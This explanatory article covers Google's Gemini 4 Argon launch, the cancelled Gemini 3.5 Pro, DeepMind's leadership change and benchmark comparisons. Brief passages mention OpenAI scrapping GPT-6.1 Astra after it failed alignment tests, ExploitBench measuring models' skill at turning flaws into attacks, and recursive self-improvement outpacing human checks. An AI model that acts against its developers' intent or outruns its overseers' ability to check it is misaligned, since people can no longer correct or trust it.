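# Gemini 4 Argon and Google's return to the AI frontier in October 2026

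## Google, its rivals and what counts as the frontier

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model that Google announced on 30 September 2026 and released worldwide on 13 October. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, then write answers, computer code or documents on request. Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented Argon as a frontier model for coding, office work in large companies and defence against cyberattacks.

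Much of the press treated the launch as an attempted comeback. Reuters described Google as "seeking to regain ground" against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a leadership shake-up, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Geo News' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) called the announcement a new attempt to catch up. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, pointed to a long gap at the top of Google's line-up.

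Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, both went straight to first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking, according to the research firm FutureSearch. Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that by early September Google's best model ranked tenth. It is therefore fair to say that Google was attempting a return, but whether it succeeded depends a good deal on how one defines the frontier.

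### Google DeepMind and the Gemini family

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with Google Brain, another of its research groups. The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers partly to that merger. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. Most people use them through the Gemini app or Google Search. Software developers use them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and pay by the amount of text sent and received.

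Before Gemini 4, Google's two main model tiers were Flash and Pro. Flash was the fast, cheap tier, which Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai called the company's "workhorse" series. Pro was the advanced tier, and a new Pro model would normally be Google's flagship, meaning its most capable released model. Flash models took less computing capacity to modify than the larger Pro models, so several research teams could try different ways of improving them in parallel, according to people cited by the Wall Street Journal, whose account Shao relays.

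Tier names rank models only within a generation. Google said in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), its summary of its May developer conference, that the new Gemini 3.5 Flash outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard coding tests. This is why the best model Google had on sale in September was a Flash model. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was promised for June and then cancelled, would have put Pro back above Flash. Google dropped the old tier names with Gemini 4, as The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) noted. Argon and the models that followed it, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, are named after chemical elements.

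### The two rivals

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the present AI boom in November 2022 and had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Its models are called GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". In September 2026, OpenAI began a new generation with GPT-6 Astra and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. For several generations these came in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable. In 2026 Anthropic added a class above Opus, with two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable is for general use, while Claude Mythos has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic restricts who may use it.

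OpenAI and Anthropic held the top of the Artificial Analysis index through the summer, and reporters meant those two companies when they wrote of Google catching up. Google also had other competitors, such as Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on the index around the start of September.

### Tokens, pre-training and agents

A token is the unit of text in which a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Argon can write up to a million tokens in one response, while Google's earlier models could write at most 64,000, or about 48,000 words. Companies also charge by the token, with separate rates for input (what the user sends) and output (what the model writes). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's newest model at the time, cost 75 cents and $3.75,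 less than a thirteenth as much for each.

Token prices are a poor guide to what a job costs, because models differ in how many tokens they produce. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same token prices as its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, released three weeks earlier. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the newer model cost about 40% more per task at a high reasoning setting, mainly because it produced 30% more output tokens and took more turns.

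Pre-training is the first and largest stage of making a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Later stages refine the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, it practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A company can build many releases on one pre-training run, and Google did. The model card (a short public description of a model and its tests) for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states that the model builds on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The card dates from August 2026, but it states that in some domains the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. A new generation takes more work. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Google hinted at Gemini 4 on 21 July. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, which followed the company's quarterly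 results that month, described the model as still in pre-training.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. To fix a bug, it might open a file, change a line, run the program's tests, read the error message and try again. Software usually called a harness carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The same model can score differently in different harnesses, which matters for the comparisons later on. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of finding one's way in unfamiliar environments. According to a footnote, the company used its own harness, which changes two settings.

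### Benchmarks and composite indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In DeepSWE, a typical benchmark for coding agents, the agent must turn a short request into a working change to an existing codebase. On version 1.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs, with overlapping margins of error, but Gemini cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus.

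Opus 5 scored well above Gemini 3.8 Flash on another agent benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 52.6% to 19.1%, according to OpenAI's launch post. Both comparisons may be accurate, because coding covers many skills and a single benchmark tests only a few of them.

Composite indexes are meant to deal with this by averaging several benchmarks into one score. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that OpenAI used, Opus 5 scored 63.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 58.7. That score is a more sensible summary than either benchmark alone, but it hides the fact that the models tied on one and were far apart on the other. It also depends on which benchmarks are included. The Vals Index, for example, covers work in finance, coding, law and tax, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), so a model that is good at contract work could rank higher there than on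 an index with more science in it.

Capability scores are also noisy. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own capabilities index and gives a range with each score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155, with a range of about 153 to 163, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scores 151, with a range of about 146 to 158. Because the ranges overlap, the four-point gap does not establish which model is more capable, and a headline about first place can rest on a smaller gap.

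### Three tests for a claim of return

A frontier model, in the ordinary sense, is one about as capable as the best that anyone has released at the time. That leaves open who does the measuring. It also leaves out models that exist but that nobody outside a company, or only a chosen few, can use. A claim that Google returned to the frontier could therefore mean any of the following:

1. *Own-chart parity:* Google's model matches or beats the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the comparison that Google itself publishes.
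2. *Outside parity:* it does so on benchmarks and indexes that organisations independent of Google run and score.
3. *Parity with unreleased models:* it matches the strongest models that the rivals hold, including those they have shown only to selected partners or to nobody.

A company can most easily show parity with its rivals in its own charts, because it picks the benchmarks, the settings and the opponents. In its model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google compared the model with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. It left out Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then near the top of the Artificial Analysis index. This is a reasonable choice for a cheap model, and the chart begins with prices, but it would mislead a reader who took it for a picture of the frontier. OpenAI's chart for GPT-6 Astra includes a Gemini figure in only about a fifth of its rows.

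Such charts are still useful when they show a rival ahead. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but the same post shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leading it on the Artificial Analysis index, 65.7 to 61.2. A result like this deserves more trust than one that favors the company publishing it, because a company that cannot show parity on a chart where it made all the choices probably has not reached it.

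Parity on outside tests is harder to arrange, because someone else chooses the tasks and applies the same rules to every model. A figure from an independent index counts as outside evidence even when a company reprints it, as OpenAI did here. But if the tasks have been public for a while, a model may have been trained on them. OpenAI was worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new set. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure how much the model had memorised, but it is a reason to prefer recent tests.

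Any judgment that a model matches its rivals also needs a date, because the model can fall behind between the start of testing and the time the results appear. Schenck (2026) observed in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Sol in the days before Google's announcement.

Parity with unreleased models is the most demanding standard and the hardest to check. A laboratory may have stronger models than the ones it sells. In April, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to a limited group of companies, citing the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release over poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026)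 gives the details. Unreleased models hardly matter to a customer choosing a product, but they matter more than released ones for judging which laboratory is technically ahead or how dangerous the strongest existing systems are.

A strict comparison would set the best model inside Google against the best inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but no outsider has all of them to test. The available evidence comes mostly from the companies' own statements, partners with early access and leaks. Google also has unreleased work. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026) describes the Fairwind Program, a limited-access scheme in which Argon itself spent its first two weeks with trusted security defenders.

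### Main events, February to early December 2026

Most of the Google dates up to October match those in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's own dated list.

- 19 February: Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only.
- 19 May: Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public; Gemini 3.5 Pro fails to arrive.
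- 21 July: Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and hints at Gemini 4.
- 13 August: Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash.
- 2 September: Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash.
- September: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna.
- 28 September: the Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 30 September: Google announces Gemini 4 Argon and gives it to Fairwind partners.
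- 13 October: Google releases Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers.
- 28 October: Google gives Gemini 4 Carbon to Fairwind partners.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2.
- 10 November: Google makes Carbon generally available.
- 12 November: Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen.
- 18 November: Google releases Gemini 4 Neon.
- 30 November: Google's introductory price for Argon, half the later rate, is due to end.

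## Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model promised for June and cancelled

Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's best model when it came out on 19 February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it the company's most advanced model for complex tasks and recommends it for advanced coding, among other uses. It was an update of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released 93 days earlier, and was the last Pro model.

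Google promised a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, on 19 May at I/O, its developer conference. Many people had expected the company to launch it that day. According to *I/O 2026* (2026), a news report on the event, the crowd was disappointed when Sundar Pichai said on stage, "Give us until next month to get it to you." He didn't explain the wait. In the edited text of the speech, also titled *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) was more definite, saying that Google was already using the model internally and that "it will be coming next month". At a press briefing before the conference, he had said that Google was still testing and refining the model and that it would "roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026). In all three statements Pichai promised the model for June, and in the last he promised it to "everyone", so a test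 with selected partners would not count as a release.

### From the missed deadline to the cancellation

By the end of June, Google had neither released the model nor set a new date. On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while Google tried to improve it, particularly at coding, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026). The public deadline had passed only sixteen days earlier, so "months" must refer to an internal timetable, presumably one that would have had the model ready for I/O. The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 6% between that Thursday and the following Tuesday, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026).

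Google replied that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners, along with an upgraded Flash model and others. In the same month, the model appeared on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. One user posted screenshots and said that it had disappeared after 30 minutes, which left time for only one drawing test. *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the episode.

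In *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, published on 21 July, Google still promised to release 3.5 Pro broadly "as soon as it's ready" and said it looked forward to doing so soon. Google also announced that it had begun pre-training Gemini 4, in its most ambitious run yet. A day later, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said in one short sentence that 3.5 Pro was in testing, then moved on to Gemini 4.

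IT之家 reported that by 11 August the research firm SemiAnalysis suspected Google had shelved the model and might bring Gemini 4 forward to replace it. Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" in September. On 30 September, the day Google announced Argon, a company spokesperson told Reuters that Google no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro. Gemini 4 came sooner than the November or December date that 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* had projected from past releases.

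Google never published a model card for 3.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's list of model cards goes from 3.1 Pro through several Flash models to Argon. The cancelled model therefore has no official scores, and the only evidence of how good it was is what insiders told reporters.

### Four Flash models instead

Google shipped four main Flash models while customers waited for a Pro. By the dates of their model cards, they were:

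- **Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May.** Pichai said at I/O that it beat 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks and produced output tokens four times as fast as other frontier models.
- **Gemini 3.6 Flash, 21 July.** Google reported 49% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, up from 37% for 3.5 Flash, and 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, up from 78.4%. The price was $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, less than for its predecessor.
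- **Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August.** Its introductory token prices were half those of 3.6 Flash.
- **Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 September.** It scored 73.7% on DeepSWE 1.1, which SiliconANGLE put 1% ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

They came 63, 23 and 20 days apart. Pichai had told analysts in July to expect Flash models at an almost monthly pace, and Google went slightly faster than that. The coding scores doubled over the 106 days, from 37% to about 74%. Google gave no version number for the July figures, so the comparison with September may not be exact.

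For 3.1 Pro users, then, a Flash model was a good replacement because it was faster and, on most tests, better. The later Flash models also came close to much more expensive rivals on some work. Google executives Tulsee Doshi and Raluca Ada Popa explained that 3.8 Flash "works harder" on complex tasks, taking extra reasoning steps and calling its tools repeatedly. This probably helps most in work like programming, where an agent can run its code, see what fails and try again. A low token price keeps the extra steps affordable.

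Extra effort can't supply facts that a model never learned. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an assessment of the May model, placed it first on one agent benchmark and on MMMU-Pro, a test with image-based questions, but behind the leading models on overall intelligence, knowledge and coding. Even with extra effort, 3.8 Flash remained far behind Claude Opus 5 on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google Cloud's documentation for developers, describes the model as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models". That seems about right, and it is an admission that the model didn't match them.

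Pichai made the strongest case for a bigger model when he told analysts in July that the next generation of frontier systems would need "much larger base models", meaning the models that pre-training produces before any refinement. If he is right, updates to Flash would not have brought Google level with its rivals, however quickly Google released them.

### The length of the gap, and what rivals released in it

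Google announced Argon 223 days after the 3.1 Pro model card and released it 236 days after the card. If 3.5 Pro had arrived on the last day of June, customers would have waited 131 days for a new top-tier model. Missing that date therefore delayed Google by about three months, measured to Argon's announcement. Even the promised wait would have been longer than the 93 days between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

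Google kept progressing, though these figures can make it look as if it stood still. 3.5 Flash overtook 3.1 Pro as its most capable released model after only 89 days, and Google announced Argon 28 days after 3.8 Flash. But it had no new large model from May to September.

Its rivals kept releasing theirs. In May, Pichai showed a chart with 3.5 Flash next to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By 30 September the models to beat were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two that The News International compared with Argon. The main releases in between were:

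- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.6 Sol by mid-July; GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September; GPT-6.1 Sol in the last days before Argon's announcement.
- **Anthropic:** Claude Fable 5 in June; Claude Opus 5 by mid-August; Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by the end of September.

In July, The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* said that without a Pro model Google was losing ground to OpenAI, Anthropic "and even Meta". In August, SemiAnalysis pointed out that Google ranked eighth among laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index, with its models behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and the best Chinese open models.

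Every month of delay also raised the standard 3.5 Pro would have to meet. A model that was competitive with Fable 5 in June might have looked ordinary by September, when it would have been compared with GPT-6 Astra.

### Pichai's denial and the talk of cost

On Alphabet's earnings call of 22 July, analysts Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan and Ross Sandler of Barclays asked about the late Pro model and whether Gemini could stay at the frontier, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. Pichai answered that Google had had "clearly frontier models" and was still at the frontier on many attributes, but needed to improve in some areas, such as coding and coding by agents.

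This was a denial that Google was losing ground, as the press reported, but a heavily qualified one. Pichai had conceded the contest in coding, which mattered most to the people asking because OpenAI and Anthropic were winning over developers there. The longer quotations in 9to5Google make his answer look more like a promise about the future. He said Google was "very confident of being at the frontier" and wanted to compete at whatever level the frontier had reached by the time Gemini 4 came out. That was a sensible aim for its next model, but it wasn't evidence of where Google stood in July.

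On the day Argon was announced, Reuters reported, in a story carried by Geo News, that Google had in recent months gone from promoting Gemini's cutting-edge capabilities to stressing how much less it cost than competing models. This is broadly right, though Google was already pitching Gemini on cost before the delay. At I/O in May, Pichai said that top companies were processing about a trillion tokens a day and would save over $1 billion a year if they moved 80% of that work to 3.5 Flash. (That implies a saving of roughly $3.40 per million tokens.) But at that time Google also claimed that 3.5 Flash was at the frontier and comparable to the best models.

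By July, Google was relying more on cost to promote its models. Its 3.6 Flash post opened with efficiency, speed and reliability, and Pichai praised the Flash series for hitting "the sweet spot of performance and cost". When Bloomberg asked about the late flagship, a spokesperson replied that Google was shipping quickly while keeping its models "highly cost-effective for customers". The reply didn't answer the question, but Google could win a comparison on price without a large model.

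Pichai had better news about the company's business. The Gemini app had 750 million monthly users in February, according to The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*. It had 900 million in May and 950 million in July. Alphabet's second-quarter revenue rose 24% to $119.8 billion. Google Cloud grew 82%, compared with the roughly 64% analysts had expected. Customers and developers were sending and receiving about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's model APIs, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

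Those are signs of a strong company, but they are little help in judging whether it had one of the best models. The app reaches people through products they already use. Cloud revenue includes income from renting computing power to other AI developers, and in that quarter Alphabet also began to count sales of its own AI chips, called TPUs, for use in customers' data centres. The Next Web noted that about $80 billion of the quarter's record $112.1 billion net income was an unrealised gain on Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, a competitor.

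Capital spending is better evidence about the future. Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, most of it for AI infrastructure. In the second quarter it spent $44.9 billion, a sum few companies could afford, and its free cash flow fell to minus $5.9 billion as a result. Investors were not reassured, and the shares fell more than 3% after hours. The spending also makes the missing model harder to explain, since Pichai told the same analysts that frontier development had priority for Google's chips.

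### Why 3.5 Pro never came out

Google itself gave almost no reasons. Before I/O it said it was still testing and refining the model, and in July it said it would release it when it was ready. Pichai admitted that Gemini in general had a weakness in coding, but he did not give this as the cause of the delay. Reuters' story on the cancellation contains no explanation from the spokesperson.

The detailed accounts come from unnamed sources, including ten current and former employees who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Li's summary, *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, Google changed the training data in late June to make the model better at coding, but the results were disappointing. A longer Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, 杨's *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*, also describes organisational problems. Google had to fit each model into Search, Maps, YouTube and other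 products, which took time. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were each building their own coding tools. Some engineers thought people should write the code, and Google at first restricted staff from using Gemini on its code for fear that company secrets would end up in training data. Frustration with these problems contributed to a series of departures that continued into August.

Some of this explains a slow start more convincingly than a missed deadline in June. Google had said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. By then, any resistance evidently wasn't stopping most of the company.

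According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, as relayed by Shao, Google discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough over Flash. This fits the public scores well. A Pro model costs more to run, so it needs a clear lead over Flash, which was getting better every few weeks. A candidate that scored, say, 60% on DeepSWE would have been well ahead of Google's best Flash model in July but well behind it in September. Flash was also easier to improve, and with Gemini 4 already in training, Google would have had less and less reason to finish 3.5 Pro. This is partly inference, but it seems the most likely explanation of why Google went from delaying the model to dropping it.

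Other explanations are guesses by outsiders. Li inferred from the change of training data in late June that Google had restarted some development after I/O, which is plausible but unconfirmed. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) also reports talks with the US government about the model's capabilities and about safety standards, but none of the reports claims that officials held up the release.

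Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, argued that Google missed the chance in coding that Anthropic and OpenAI took because it had put more of its resources into search and into models that handle images and video. Google rejected the criticism, replying that progress towards general AI depends on agents, coding, robotics and simulated worlds. 李 reports both sides in *Gemini 3.5 Pro延迟发布、人才持续流失*. Khan may well be right about how Google fell behind in coding, but Google chose those priorities before 3.5 Pro, and Pichai presumably knew about them when he promised the model for June.

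## The change of leadership at Google DeepMind and the making of Gemini 4

On 5 August 2026, two weeks after telling investors that Gemini 4 was in training, Sundar Pichai put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind, the laboratory developing the model. Kavukcuoglu, who had been the laboratory's chief technology officer, became senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He took over the day-to-day running from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it from the start. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, was leaving after 27 years to start a company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff about the changes the same day, under the title *The next chapter of our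 AI momentum*.

Pichai and Hassabis both presented the move as something Hassabis wanted. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had "been spending a lot of his time engaging externally" and that they had long discussed a role for him in shaping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was close and wanted time for the big picture. Neither mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was then five weeks late. But Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier", so he evidently wasn't content with the pace.

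For Gemini, the handover was probably less abrupt than it looked. Hassabis wrote that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years. He started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. He moved from London to California in 2025 to be closer to Google's leaders, especially its co-founder Sergey Brin, according to *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), the Arabic version of a Financial Times interview with him.

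The promotion mainly broadened Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities. In addition to the models, he now oversees the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. He also remains Google's chief AI architect, which lets him help settle disputes between teams over the company's scarce AI chips.

### Who left, and for where

Pichai named two people who were leaving, but the website of their startup, Discovery Loop, listed four founders. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* identified the other two as Oriol Vinyals, who described himself as "Gemini co-lead", and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. Dean's LinkedIn page listed him as overall co-technical lead of Gemini. The Next Web concluded that both of Gemini's leads had quit on the day Google named their new boss.

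Gemini had three technical leads in June, when 凤凰网科技's interview *对话Gemini负责人* (2026) introduced Vinyals as joint head with Dean and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Morris lists all three among the veteran researchers who left over the summer, so Gemini lost all its technical leads within about three months of the interview.

Shazeer's departure is well supported, but the reports that he and others joined rival laboratories need a better source. MindStudio's *Gemini 4 Release Date*, a blog post from a software vendor, reports Shazeer moving to OpenAI, and John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel moving to Anthropic. Jumper would be a serious loss, since he shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold. But the same post states that Google eventually shipped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it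 never did, and gives "late 2025" as the expected release date for Gemini 4.

The founders of Discovery Loop left on good terms. Alphabet invested in the company, and Google is to supply its computing power for the first year. Discovery Loop wants to automate the research cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, reading the results and starting again, and to run thousands of these cycles in parallel. It will start with machine learning, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the company plans to improve its own AI designs first. Vinyals admitted that the plan has a gap, because current models are not very good at coming up with new ideas to try. He had been helping to run Gemini until that week, so his opinion also bears on Google's own use of AI in research, which is discussed below.

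Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that had suspected Google of shelving 3.5 Pro, wrote in August that Gemini was finished and that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. According to Morris, Gemini researchers put the report up at their desks as motivation. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft, was calmer, pointing out that corporate laboratories have always struggled to combine research with products. The Next Web added that researchers have often left to build something.

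Google announced Argon eight weeks after the reorganisation. SemiAnalysis was clearly wrong about the next model, but Argon's arrival doesn't prove that the departures were harmless. Google was already training Gemini 4 when Dean and Vinyals left, and the three leads had presumably helped design it. Any damage from their absence should show up in models that Google began after August.

By the same reasoning, Kavukcuoglu's promotion contributed little to Argon, though his earlier work as technology chief may have contributed a good deal. He told the Financial Times that Google had not become good overnight, but had worked out which investments it needed and placed the right bets six or seven months earlier. That would be April or May, when Hassabis still ran the laboratory and Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals still led Gemini.

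### The run announced in July

Google disclosed very little about how it made Gemini 4. On 21 July it called this its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", but did not say when the run had started or how large it was. On the earnings call the next day, Pichai told analysts, "We are now training Gemini 4", and said he was very excited by the progress he saw internally, according to 9to5Google.

Pichai said on the same call that the next generation would need "much larger base models", which implies that Gemini 4 is larger than the Pro models before it. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A model with more parameters can generally learn more from its data, but it costs more to train and to run. Pichai didn't say how much larger the base models would be, so Argon's exact size relative to 3.1 Pro is unknown.

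It is also unclear whether Argon came out of that run. Kavukcuoglu announced the model on 30 September, 71 days after Google's July statement. In that time Google would have had to finish pre-training, put the model through reinforcement learning and other later stages, and test it for safety. If the run had started on 21 July, that would have been very fast for the company's largest ever.

The simplest explanation is that the run was well under way before Google mentioned it. Pichai is unlikely to have been excited by the progress of a run that had started only a day earlier. Hassabis wrote of "great progress" on new models including Gemini 4 only two weeks later. If Google made its main bets in April or May, it may have started training soon afterwards.

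Alternatively, Argon may have come from an earlier or smaller run, and the ambitious run may have produced a model that Google released later or has yet to release. No public source settles the matter. A single run that started earlier seems more likely, because nobody has reported a second run and Google used the name Gemini 4 for both the model it was training in July and the one it launched in September. The shared name is not proof, since Google can give it to any model.

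### Why a careful forecast was eight months out

The uncertain start date measurably affected at least one forecast. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* estimated the date of general release as a set of percentiles. A 10th percentile of 15 March 2027, for example, means a 10% chance of release by that day.

| | Date | Days after 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual release | 13 October 2026 | 84 |
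| 10th percentile | 15 March 2027 | 237 |
| 25th percentile | 1 May 2027 | 284 |
| Median | 15 June 2027 | 329 |
| 75th percentile | 1 October 2027 | 437 |
| 90th percentile | 15 February 2028 | 574 |

Argon came out five months before the forecast's 10th percentile and eight months before its median. Events should fall before a good forecaster's 10th percentile about one time in ten, so an early arrival doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad, but the size of this miss is more of a problem.

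Google's statement established only that pre-training had begun by 21 July, but FutureSearch treated this latest possible date as the actual start. The error affected every later date in its forecast, which also allowed for standard evaluation times and for disruption from the reorganisation, including a 15% chance that organisational delays would push the release past the end of 2027.

If the forecast's median interval of 329 days was right, pre-training for the 13 October 2026 release began on 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The 10th percentile, 237 days, implies a start on 18 February 2026, the day before Gemini 3.1 Pro was released. Either would be a natural time to begin a new generation, so the forecast could have had sensible intervals and been wrong only about the starting point.

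If Google began training only in April or May, however, it released the model about five months later, and the forecast's intervals were also too long. The allowance for disruption added to the error. Google lost its senior Gemini researchers and still shipped early, probably because they had already made many of the decisions that Argon depended on.

9to5Google used a cruder method and came much closer. It guessed November or December based on past releases, which didn't require knowing when training had started, and the start of that range was off by less than three weeks.

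Prediction markets may have done better still, but the evidence is poor. According to a MindStudio post, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a release at 68% by 31 October and 85% by 30 November. The post doesn't give the date of those odds or specify whether the bet required general availability, and its other errors are reason enough not to rely on its numbers.

### Google's explanation for the gain

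Artificial Analysis scored Argon at 53 on its Intelligence Index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 above Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores come from a different version of the index than the one in OpenAI's chart for GPT-6 Astra. The firm attributed the gains to better work as an agent and fewer hallucinations, meaning wrong answers where the model should have admitted it didn't know. Later training can improve both, so the larger base model need not account for all of the gain.

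One possible cause that got particular attention was that AI had helped to build its own successor. This is called recursive self-improvement when each generation of models helps to make the next. It matters for safety as well as competition, because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could leave people too little time to check what they are building.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no significant acceleration of the research and development process as a whole. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the process but that humans remained involved.

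The first finding fits Google's internal index of its models' capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. If AI were speeding up the whole process, one would expect the index to rise faster over time. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

These findings seem at first to conflict with how much code AI now writes at Google. According to figures from the same safety report, cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. If writing code were the main constraint on researchers, progress should have sped up considerably over those five months.

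But about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. And coding is only part of research, which also involves things like choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips and judging the results. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that coding takes up 30% of a project's time and AI makes it five times faster. Coding then takes 6% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make it just 1.4 times as fast. AI could therefore write nearly all the code without changing the overall pace very much. This also fits with Vinyals's view that models are weak at thinking of new ideas.

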